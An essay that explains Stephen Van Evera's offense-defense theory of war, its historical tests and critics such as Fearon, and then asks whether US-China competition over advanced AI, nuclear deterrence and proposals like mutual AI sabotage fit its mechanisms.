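# Van Evera's offense-defense theory of war and its application to AI races

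## Van Evera's theory: why easy conquest leads to war

Offense-defense theory is a family of ideas in international relations whose main claim is that war becomes more likely when conquering a state is easy compared with defending it, or when leaders believe that it is. Robert Jervis wrote the classic statement of the theory in 1978. Twenty years later Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expanded it in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), which describes ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. He distilled the article from a book published the next year. That book, *Causes of War*, calls easy conquest a "master cause" that contributes to several other causes of war. Scholars and policy analysts now ask whether competition over advanced AI, especially between the United States and China, triggers the same mechanisms.

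### What counts as easy conquest

Van Evera uses "offense" to mean taking and holding territory. His theory does not cover attacks that seize no territory, such as raids, which are offensive only in a tactical sense.

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to conquer a state compared with defending it. Van Evera suggests measuring it either by the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer and subjugate a target with comparable resources, or by the resource advantage an aggressor would need to reach a given chance of success. Defense is nearly always easier than conquest by either measure, so he uses "offense dominance" loosely, to mean that conquest is easier than usual, though not necessarily easier than defense.

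The offense-defense balance depends on doctrine and troop deployments as well as weapons. When Stalin moved most of the Red Army out of strong defensive lines between 1939 and 1941, he made attack easier for himself and for Hitler. Oceans and mountains help defenders. Popular governments have also helped defenders since about 1800, because they can safely arm their citizens for guerrilla war. Van Evera also counts diplomacy. Defensive alliances and "balancing", in which neutral states join the weaker side, make conquest harder, while "bandwagoning", in which they join the stronger side, makes it easier. His critics object to including diplomacy more than to including any other factor.

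### Ten routes from easy conquest to war

Van Evera letters his explanations A to J. When conquest is easy:

- A: Aggression costs less and succeeds more often, which tempts even fairly benign powers to expand.
- B: States find their borders hard to defend and expand in search of safer ones.
- C: States resist one another's expansion more fiercely, because a rival can turn a small gain into a larger one.
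- D: Moving first pays more, which encourages preemptive attack (force used first because the other side seems about to strike).
- E: Windows grow larger. A window is a period in which a state is temporarily stronger than a rival, or is about to become weaker, and it encourages preventive attack (force used now because the balance will worsen later).
- F: Governments more often try a fait accompli, a sudden move, made without warning, that leaves others to accept it or fight.
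- G: States negotiate less and reach fewer agreements.
- H: Governments keep their foreign and defense policies more secret.
- I: States race harder and faster to build arms.
- J: Conquest grows easier still, because states buy more offensive forces, alliances turn offensive, and help reaches threatened allies too late.

In each explanation, offense dominance produces the phenomenon on the list, which then makes war more likely. In B, if an army can cross a frontier easily, the state behind that frontier wants the strong points, strategic depth and raw materials on the other side for its own security, even if it doesn't want an empire. Its neighbors have the same motive, so each expects attack from the others, which gives it a further reason to expand. Van Evera argues that B and C share a cause. When conquest is easy, resources are more "cumulative", meaning that a state can use what it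 has conquered to conquer more.

Van Evera admits one opposing effect. When conquest is easy, states content with the existing order help an aggressor's victims more readily, because each can see that a neighbor's fall may lead to its own. He judges that the self-reinforcing effects under J more than offset this, but he does not measure either.

None of the ten requires conquest to actually be easy, because leaders who wrongly believe it is easy will act the same way. The theory therefore has a real and a perceived variant, and the perceived variant has to account for most of the wars the theory explains, because real offense dominance is rare. By Van Evera's count, no great power has permanently lost its sovereignty since 1789, and unprovoked aggressors have overrun a great power only twice, both times France (in 1870–71 and 1940). Exaggerated fear of conquest is much more common. He counts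 six cases in which aggressors overran a great power that had provoked them, usually through needless belligerence.

### Three historical tests

If the theory is right, war should be more common in periods when conquest is easy or leaders think it is. The states that feel most exposed, or see the best chances to expand, should also fight the most. Van Evera tested these predictions on Europe since 1789, ancient China, and the United States since 1789.

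For Europe he scored each era himself. He asked whether technology, doctrine, geography, social order, alliances and balancing favored attackers or defenders, asked what elites believed about each, and weighted the answers roughly as standard histories do. He calls the results "author's estimates". His overall scores for the great powers are these:

| Period | Balance favored | Elites believed it favored | Great-power war |
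|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The most famous period in Van Evera's table is 1890–1918. Machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railroads gave defenders an enormous advantage, yet Europe's militaries adopted offensive war plans and persuaded civilians that a quick offensive would decide the next war. Van Evera finds that nine of his ten phenomena were widespread in those years, all except the failure to negotiate. Germany and Austria instigated the July 1914 crisis with a fait accompli, partly to close a window of vulnerability, and Russia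 and France then mobilized preemptively.

This is also the only row in which the overall balance and the overall belief differ. Van Evera concludes that war follows belief much more closely than it follows the actual balance, but in his own scoring that comparison rests on a single period.

The theory also fits the pattern of which states started wars. Prussia, later Germany, had the most exposed borders and the most tempting opportunities, and it started the most major wars (1864, 1866, 1914 and 1939, with a share of the blame for 1870). Britain and the United States, protected by water, joined several European wars but in Van Evera's judgment started none, though Britain shares responsibility for the Crimean War. He rates the European test as fairly strong because he knows of no rival theory that predicts the same rise and fall. He has less evidence on the ten phenomena, because he could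 track only A and B across the whole period and had fragments for the rest.

In China between 722 and 221 BCE, mass infantry, conscription and better siege engines gradually strengthened attackers. Warfare had once followed a code that confined it to certain seasons and forbade killing the enemy's wounded. Over time, war became nearly constant and armies massacred prisoners, until one state conquered all the others in a nine-year campaign. Van Evera calls this test weak because historians know too little about ancient Chinese politics to rule out other causes.

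The United States has been the most secure great power since 1815. It has fought other great powers only three times, in 1812, 1917 and 1941, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five such wars each over the same two centuries. Van Evera considers this test a little stronger than the Chinese one but still rather weak. Democracy or the lack of a border with another great power might also explain the restraint.

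The case studies test whether war rises and falls with the balance, and whether offense dominance brings on the ten phenomena, but not whether the phenomena cause war. Van Evera acknowledges this in a footnote, explaining that scholars argue less about the effects of arms races, secrecy and the rest than about their causes, and "most agree that they cause trouble." The book only partly fills this gap. It includes separate case studies of windows and first-move advantages, but Van Evera does not directly test whether states that face more windows fight more wars, because collecting the data would take a massive effort. Stam (2001), reviewing the book for the *American Political Science Review*, thought that it succeeded in framing hypotheses but was less successful in testing them.

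### Would easy conquest make leaders more careful?

James Fearon argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), first presented in 1995, that a stronger offense can discourage war by making it a bigger gamble. A ruler can fight over border fortresses with little fear of losing the capital when defenders are strong, but when attackers are strong, one lost battle may bring down the regime, and most rulers dislike that kind of risk.

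Suppose two identical states are competing for a region, and each values a share *x* of it at √*x*, so the first half is worth more to it than the second. If war is equally likely to end in total victory or total defeat, its expected value is 0.5, the same as holding a quarter of the region in peace. Both states therefore prefer any peaceful split that leaves each of them at least a quarter. If a third equally likely outcome is a stalemate that divides the region in half, the expected value of war rises to about 0.57. This less risky war leaves less room for a bargain, because the shares that both sides prefer to fighting shrink from 25–75 percent to 32–68 percent. Fearon does not claim that this effect always dominates. The same fast-moving armies that make defeat total can also raise the reward for striking first, which makes war more likely.

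Van Evera granted that the argument "seems deductively sound" but replied that very few policymakers have ever cited offense dominance as a reason for caution. His reply is fair as a description of what leaders said, but it does not answer Fearon's evidence about their actions.

Using Jack Levy's data on great-power conflict, Fearon counts 20 wars with great powers on both sides between 1648 and 1789, or 0.14 a year, and four between 1815 and 1913, or 0.04 a year. The median war involving a great power lasted four years in the earlier period and less than ten months in the later one. Wars should be long contests of siege and attrition where defenders are strong, and short and decisive where attackers are, so these figures suggest that war was more frequent when defense dominated, the reverse of the theory's prediction. Fearon adds that Europe went 24 years without a major war after 1890,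 when belief in the offensive was at its height. The "high" score for 1890–1918 depends heavily on the last four years.

Fearon reports two facts that support the theory. Great powers have avoided war with each other since nuclear weapons spread. Also, 59 of the 67 interstate wars since 1815 were between neighbors or states separated by less than 150 miles of water, which fits the theory if distance helps the defender. The French Revolution complicates his own explanation for the peaceful nineteenth century. It changed the basis on which monarchs claimed to rule, and after it, monarchs who lost a war could be deposed at home as well as by the enemy. Both changes would make rulers careful, and his data cannot separate their effects.

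*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, presents a formal model that supports Van Evera in this dispute, with a qualification. Two equal states each spend *a* on arms and share disputed issues worth *v*. In the simplest version, peace is worth (1 − *a* + *v*/2)/(1 − *δ*) to each state, where *δ* is the weight it puts on the future. War is worth 1 − *a* + *p*(*m*)·*w*/(1 − *δ*), where *w* is the prize for winning, *m* is the offensive advantage, and *p*(*m*) is the attacker's chance of winning. A rise in *m* increases that chance but doesn't change the value of peace, so at some point attacking becomes the better choice. As *m* goes from one extreme to the other, the states move from certain peace to certain war.

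But these states care only about their average payoff, while Fearon's argument depends on states being averse to risk. The model shows what happens without that aversion, so it does not refute his argument. Bressler and colleagues also find that stronger offense is not always worse for states. When they extend the model so that states choose their own arms spending and war unfolds as a series of operations, welfare is highest when defense is very strong. It is lowest in the middle, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long, and somewhat higher again when offense is so strong that wars end quickly. They warn against taking comfort from this, since governments have often expected a quick war and got years of attrition.

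### Can anyone measure the balance?

Van Evera and Fearon disagree partly because they rate the same years differently. Van Evera considers 1815–56 defense-dominant because the mass armies of the Napoleonic period had gone and Britain stood ready to balance. Fearon answers that if rulers know how to raise a mass army, small standing forces only make a sudden offensive more rewarding. He thinks Van Evera's account of the century rests almost entirely on British and German diplomacy, and that counting diplomacy as part of the balance "pushes the hypothesis towards tautology." Satisfied states will form defensive alliances and stay at peace whatever the military technology. They may even balance *because* they fear a strong offense, in which case a period of dangerous technology would appear peaceful in the record.

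Fearon proposes instead measuring the offense-defense balance by how long and how decisive wars are. Van Evera endorsed a similar measure in his 1984 dissertation, the share of territory that changes hands, but did not use it. Such a measure could be used to predict how often states fight, but using it to predict whether attackers win would be circular. Van Evera's Chinese test already relies partly on outcomes, since he infers the growing power of the offense from the fall in the number of independent states, from two hundred to seven to one.

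Fearon also distinguishes the offense-defense balance from military superiority. Germany learned to use tanks before its rivals did, which raised its chances of a successful attack. If its rivals could have used tanks to defend just as effectively once they had learned how, then the balance of power changed in the 1930s, but the offense-defense balance did not. Van Evera's first measure partly avoids this confusion by specifying comparable resources, but two states with equal resources can still differ in skill.

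Other scholars made the same complaints. *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Davis, Finel and colleagues, winter 1998–99) challenged Van Evera's article and a companion piece by Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, and all three replied. *Must War Find a Way?* (Betts 1999), a long review of Van Evera's book, called the broad balance a "gross megavariable" that mixes relative power with the ease of attack. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001), which is sympathetic to the approach, identified a problem in Van Evera's scores for the 1930s. Germany exaggerated how far diplomacy favored attackers, and the other powers exaggerated how far military conditions favored defenders. Van Evera averaged the two errors, so he recorded a perception close to reality even though almost everyone was wrong.

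Lynn-Jones reports that at a Harvard conference in September 2000, Van Evera argued that his theory passes many empirical tests and challenged his critics to find mistakes in his scoring or show where the evidence failed to support the theory. This puts the burden of proof on the critics but does not settle whether the scores are right, because a scholar who cannot reproduce them cannot easily correct them either. Defining the offense-defense balance more narrowly would not solve the measurement problem. Lynn-Jones imagines a yearly exercise at a US Army training ground in which the attacking commander keeps buying more forces until the attack succeeds, say, 70 or 90 percent of the time. The exercise would measure only technology, not what leaders in 1914 believed.

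He suggests not averaging across a whole international system. He argues that most of the factors on Van Evera's list work better for explaining one state's incentives to adopt an offensive strategy, and he would add that state's relative power to the list.

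## Does AI make conquest easier, or only seem to?

Van Evera's mechanisms apply to competition over AI only if AI makes conquest easier or leaders believe it does. Many writers say that AI favors the offense, but they often use "offense" in a different sense than he did.

### Two meanings of offense dominance

Van Evera's term "offense dominance" is about conquering states, but much writing about AI uses it to mean that doing harm is easier than preventing it. The usual examples are pathogens and software. Someone who designs a new virus can release it long before anyone has a vaccine. A hacker needs only one flaw in a power grid's software, while the grid's operators have to find and fix them all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the worry that AI could favor attackers by helping states or private groups invent biological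 weapons.

An advantage in doing harm does not by itself make conquest easier. A conqueror has to defeat or bypass an army and then control the country. A pathogen does neither, and it may infect the attacker's own people. Terrorists who gained the ability to make one would still have no army to occupy territory.

No country can reliably protect its cities from a nuclear attack, so nuclear weapons make harm much easier than protection. Yet Van Evera thinks they make conquest harder, because a state that can destroy an invader's cities is extremely dangerous to invade. He thinks they favor defenders even more than machine guns, trenches and railroads did before 1914.

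The two meanings overlap. A cyberattack on a hospital only does harm, but one that blinds an air-defense network an hour before an invasion helps the invader. Van Evera also counts subversion as offense, because a government that fears a foreign-inspired revolution behaves much like one that fears invasion. In 1792 France's revolutionary government and the Austrian monarchy each worried that the other would subvert it, and both became more aggressive.

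AI that could topple governments through propaganda would therefore count as making conquest easier. James Fearon doubts that this will happen. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), he expects AI to help individuals, small groups and states spread distrust, but calls it "fanciful" that anyone could use it to win over huge majorities. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) adds that people who suspect a message is enemy propaganda may resist an occupier harder. Distrust could still matter to Van Evera's theory, because he argues that frail regimes are more frightened of unfriendly neighbors.

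### The balance can change as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) made an early attempt to apply offense-defense theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that AI could make war more likely if it favors the offense and less likely if it favors the defense.

The essay is based on a journal article, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which generalizes one of Van Evera's measures of the balance, though the essay does not name him. That measure assumes the two sides have comparable resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe hold the ratio between the two sides' investments fixed and examine what happens as both investments grow. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, growth first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

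Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose an army can cross a border at ten points, and one unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at any one of them. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force that breaks through |
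|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 units | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 5 units | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row. When both are small, the attacker exploits thinly held stretches of border, which disappear as the armies grow.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect effects like this to matter more as AI spreads, because AI lets states cheaply multiply some capabilities, such as drones and the discovery of software flaws. Better search tools would at first help attackers find flaws that defenders had missed. If the tools became good enough for defenders to find nearly every flaw, attackers would have little left to exploit. That result depends on defenders fixing what they find, but operators of critical infrastructure often leave known flaws unpatched for years. AI could therefore favor attackers in cyberspace only for a time, or only against some targets, such as power grids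 but not web browsers.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The strongest case that AI could make a great power conquerable concerns nuclear weapons. Van Evera argues that since 1945 an aggressor has needed a nuclear first-strike capability to conquer a great power, the ability to strike so thoroughly that the victim cannot inflict unacceptable damage in return. Nuclear weapons are powerful, small, light and cheap, so a state can easily keep enough of them safe to retaliate. Van Evera calls great powers with this second-strike capability "essentially unconquerable." In a war between the United States and China, AI could change that only by helping one of them destroy the other's weapons before launch or stop them in flight.

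Some writers think AI might make conquest easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that autonomous weapons could quickly knock out nuclear forces and their command systems, and that AI-based intelligence could reveal the positions of warheads, missiles and submarines. As such a strike became more feasible, every nuclear power would have to assume that its arsenal was at greater risk.

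*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for how much a second-strike capability restrains an attacker. A first strike is worth attempting only if the prize is worth at least (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, *D* is the damage from nuclear war if it fails, and *I* is the loss from acting at all. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 10 percent chance of success requires a prize worth at least 910, while one with a 90 percent chance requires a prize worth only about 12. The paper then contrasts this standoff with a race to AGI. It argues that such a race allows no credible second strike, because the first state to build an AGI that serves its aims will dominate its rival in every domain.

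Fearon rejects that premise. He does not cite Van Evera in the chapter, and he criticized the theory in the 1990s, but the two agree that nuclear weapons protect states from conquest. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that even superintelligence would be unlikely to remove this protection from a state that deploys its forces well.

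He begins with the complexity of a disarming strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time, using thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people. If a strike depended on a thousand independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 percent. A real plan could tolerate some failures, but a single surviving submarine might be enough to destroy several cities.

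Nobody could test such a strike under real conditions. An AGI could simulate it, but the simulations would rest on assumptions about the enemy that no one could check, so Fearon does not see how the AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A leader who ordered the strike would risk the country's largest cities on an untested forecast.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Decoys multiply the number of targets. If a commander chooses between options by flipping a coin in private, no adversary can predict the choice, however intelligent it is. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from many sensors to find every weapon may require more computation than any machine could perform.

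An attacker could instead try to hack the command system. Fearon's proposed defense is stricter air-gapping, which means physically separating critical computers from outside networks, along with strong encryption and codes kept on paper. Even a successful cyberattack on communications would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to launch a physical strike or overthrow the government.

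Missile defense faces similar problems, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's work supports Fearon's conclusion. They examined missiles fired at a warship and found that increasing the numbers of both missiles and interceptors probably keeps favoring the attacker, because each interceptor has some chance of missing and interceptors packed too closely would interfere with one another. If 4 percent of missiles get past the defenses, 4 of 100 reach the target, and 40 of 1,000 do. Between nuclear great powers, the threat of retaliation by those 40 missiles would deter a first strike.

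Fearon notes that a state facing a near-perfect missile shield could also deliver its weapons by smuggling small devices into the enemy's cities in advance, releasing underwater drones near ports, or hiding weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defenses. Fearon concludes that AI could block all of these options only if it gave one side something close to mind control.

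The argument from untestability is stronger than the others because an attacker cannot be sure that a disarming strike will work, even if the defender has done nothing new. Decoys, air-gapping and new delivery systems help only if the defender recognizes the threat and responds in time.

### Conventional war

Nuclear weapons do not protect every country or every disputed island, so AI could still make conquest easier where they don't. Fearon guesses that if several states have AGI, it will favor the defender in conventional war. Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, and better surveillance and targeting make them easier to hit. If each side also suspects that the other has hacked its systems, both will be less confident in complicated operations, which could mildly discourage them from starting a war.

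Weisiger reaches a similar conclusion from the record of modern warfare. Massed troops are easy to destroy, while dispersed and hidden defenders are hard to break through. An AGI might find the route through a prepared defense with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble, because French and British commanders could have cut off the advancing army if they had reacted faster. An AGI might pick the best available gamble, but the attack would still be risky.

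He also doubts that an advantage would last. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and netting. An army that relied on AI-controlled machines would lose many of them and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. Even victory on the battlefield might not bring control of the country, as the United States learned in Afghanistan and Iraq. This matters because Van Evera measures the ease of conquest by whether an aggressor could subjugate a state as well as defeat it.

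Both scholars make exceptions. Weisiger expects a wider gap between armies that use AI well and armies unprepared for modern war. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan is the most important exception for the US-China race because it has no nuclear weapons of its own. AI could make Taiwan easier to conquer without making China or the United States easier to conquer.

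### What a large lead could change

The best reply to Fearon is that his countermeasures take time and one side might be far ahead. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, and that a large AI lead could put their survival in doubt.

Fearon himself thinks a lead would matter in some circumstances. If only one state had an AI that could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications, sensors and targeting, its conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic. He also accepts that AI could improve the odds of a nuclear first strike if the target's forces stay as they are today. He expects the threatened state to respond, but how quickly it did so would depend on its politics and bureaucracy,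 and the response could bring a costly and dangerous arms race.

The pace of AI progress makes this reply stronger. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress, and a defender might not understand a new threat until it was too late to build a defense.

Delay affects the attacker too. An attacker has to build new sensors, interceptors and drones and train people to use them, and rivals may notice before it finishes. Software can spread much faster, so a sudden lead would probably matter most in cyberspace. But defenders can take some of the most useful precautions there, such as air-gapping, before they know what the threat will be.

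A large lead could therefore weaken a rival's second-strike capability for a time, but the leading state would still struggle to be sure it had disarmed its rival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the question for *Foreign Affairs*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. Fearon also thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

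### What leaders believe

Leaders may act as if Fearon were wrong about the weapons even if he is right, and the perceived variant of Van Evera's theory requires only that they do. Karl Mueller, drawing on research on deterrence in another chapter of the same collection, similarly argues that how fast AI advances and what follows when AGI arrives matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe about them. A government might use force because it thinks a rival is about to acquire the means for a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is impossible.

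Such beliefs could be badly wrong because AI is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war.

Leaders have often made this kind of mistake. The Brookings commentary *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that wars often begin when an aggressor expects a quick victory, and that new technology often encourages this expectation. Its examples include Germany's plan to defeat France rapidly in 1914, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the American invasion of Iraq and Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine. AI might encourage the same confidence by seeming to offer a quick way to kill or cut off an enemy's leaders. The examples fit Van Evera's theory, but they are all wars that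 happened. Showing that such beliefs make war more likely would also require counting the times leaders expected an easy victory and did not attack.

Weisiger's reassurance also depends on what leaders believe. He thinks the military pursuit of AI will be destabilizing only if they accept inflated claims about how soon and how much AI will change war.

There is little evidence from 2026 about whether leaders think AI makes conquest easier. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is leading China, citing a *New York Times* report from September 2026. In 2024 a US congressional commission had already recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. These statements suggest that some American officials expect the winner to gain a great deal, but not that they think AI will make China conquerable,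 since the expected gain could be in markets.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that its leaders may be content to let American companies get there first, then copy their work and put it to better use. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If they think this way, they have less reason to see an American lead as a threat to China's survival. But even a government that chooses not to race can fear what a rival would do with a decisive lead.

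## Windows of opportunity and preventive attacks on AI projects

Fear of what a rival could do in a few years could be enough to make a government attack the rival's AI projects, even if it doesn't believe either could conquer the other today. Two of Van Evera's explanations concern timing. Explanation D covers the reward for striking first in a crisis, and explanation E covers the temptation to fight before the balance gets worse.

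### How a small shift becomes decisive

Van Evera uses an example to show why shifts in power matter more when conquest is easy. Suppose one state has twice its rival's forces, and then the ratio reverses. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer it, the reversal matters little, because neither state could conquer the other before and neither can now. If an attacker needs only 1.5 times as many, the first state could have conquered its rival before the reversal, and the rival can conquer it now.

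In explanation D, a surprise attack causes the shift, while in explanation E it comes more slowly, as one state's economy or army outgrows the other's. Easy conquest also makes a preventive war more likely to succeed, because the declining state can overrun the rising one while it still has the chance. Where defenders are strong, a declining state can protect itself even after it declines, and an attack to stop the decline will probably fail.

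The same two thresholds can show how much AI would have to change the military balance. In this illustration, which uses invented growth rates, two states start with equal forces, and AI then makes one state's forces more effective in battle.

| Advantage an attacker needs | Gain needed if the rival gains nothing | Gain needed if the rival gains 50 percent | Time needed if the leader's relative strength doubles every year |
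|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 50 percent | 125 percent | 7 months |
| 3 to 1 | 200 percent | 350 percent | 19 months |

The higher threshold gives the rival one more doubling period, here a year, to catch up or find a countermeasure. If strength doubled every month, the rival would gain only a month.

AI could also change the threshold. If it lowered the advantage an attacker needs from 3:1 to 1.5:1, a state with half its rival's forces would become conquerable even if neither side added troops. Fearon and Weisiger expect AI to help conventional defenders, which would raise the threshold. Force ratios matter less between states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the table fits a war over Taiwan better than an invasion of China or the United States.

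In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his MIT course notes, Van Evera lists three requirements for a first strike: the attacker has to move secretly, the move has to shift the force ratio, and the offense has to be strong enough to turn that shift into further gains. An AI-driven cyberattack on a rival's command systems might meet the first two and still achieve little if the attacker could not then invade or disarm its victim. Van Evera thinks real first-move advantages are very rare, though states often imagine them. He also thinks two states almost never both worry that the other will attack out of fear, because leaders seldom see themselves as threatening. If he is right, the kind of crisis that worries Fearon, in which each side expects the other to strike, is less likely than it may seem.

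### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

Windows can cause war even when conquest is no easier than usual. In his notes and his 1999 book, Van Evera treats changes in relative power as a separate cause of war. His examples include Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Declining states also negotiate in haste, and may not take the time to warn a rival how far they will go. But he calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality," and quotes Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide from fear of death.

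The standard explanation for why the two states would fight instead of making a deal is the commitment problem, described in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

A simple example shows how this can lead to war. Two states are dividing something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 20, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning now but only 30 percent next year.

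Fighting now is worth 120 to the declining state (70 percent of 200, minus 20). By next year, fighting would be worth only 10, so the rival would have no reason to concede more than that. Even if the rival gave up the whole 100 this year, the declining state would end up with 110, so it prefers war. Both states would do better under a deal that gave the declining state 65 each year. It would get 130, and the rival would get 70 instead of the 40 it could expect from war. The deal fails because the rival would break it in the second year.

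Only a large shift has this effect. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, the rival could offer it as much as 130 over the two years, and the declining state would do better to accept than to fight. When conquest is easy, a large drop is more likely because a small change in forces has a bigger effect on who would win.

A state that expects its rival to reach AGI first is in the position of the declining state. An American president could sincerely promise not to use AGI to coerce China, but a successor could abandon the promise once China was too weak to resist. Some American statements make such a promise even harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority."

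China's position would be much less desperate if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after losing the race. The commitment problem is therefore most dangerous if leaders think AGI would also take away that ability to retaliate.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to manage this fear in their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

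Wildeford and Oscar Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal assumes the first state to build superintelligence could use it to build even more powerful AI and eventually dominate the world. To prevent this, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first perhaps by covertly degrading the training of its models, and if necessary by attacking its data centers. If every government expected this response, none would try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this form of deterrence already exists.

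*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims: that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that it will therefore resort to sabotage, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Deterrence fails if any of these claims is false. The third depends on how American leaders behave under pressure, which better technology would not settle.

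Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were among the proposal's early critics in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in its rival's homeland, which neither China nor the United States could do without nuclear weapons. The second is that the attacker would need reliable intelligence about the rival's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, also argues that the proposal understates the difficulty of reliable observation.

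Even with good intelligence, a government might not know when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so there may be no clear threshold. A government that attacked too early might start a war over a project that posed little danger. If it waited too long, the rival might already have AI that could stop the attack. A state close to superintelligence would therefore have a reason to speed up, even though the threat of attack was meant to make it stop.

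Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which rests on second-strike capability. Under MAIM, each side would stay ready to strike first and watch the other's projects so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

These objections partly conflict. If everyone can see that an attack would fail, the threat of one will neither deter anyone nor start a war. The danger is greatest when a government wrongly believes an attack would work.

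In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics by restating the central claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They believe that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right stabilizing measures can make this less dangerous. This reasonably answers the charge that they are inventing a new danger, but it does not address the difficulty of hitting hundreds of targets.

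Data centers have already become targets in war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. A preventive strike on data centers in China or the United States would start a war with a nuclear power.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examined the question in detail. They later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes the four variables in the revised version:

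- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict over excessive demands once the rival is stronger

Van Evera's theory implies that easy conquest worsens all four. It magnifies the effect of a shift in power, makes an attack more likely to succeed with tolerable losses, and gives states more reason to expect aggression from their neighbors.

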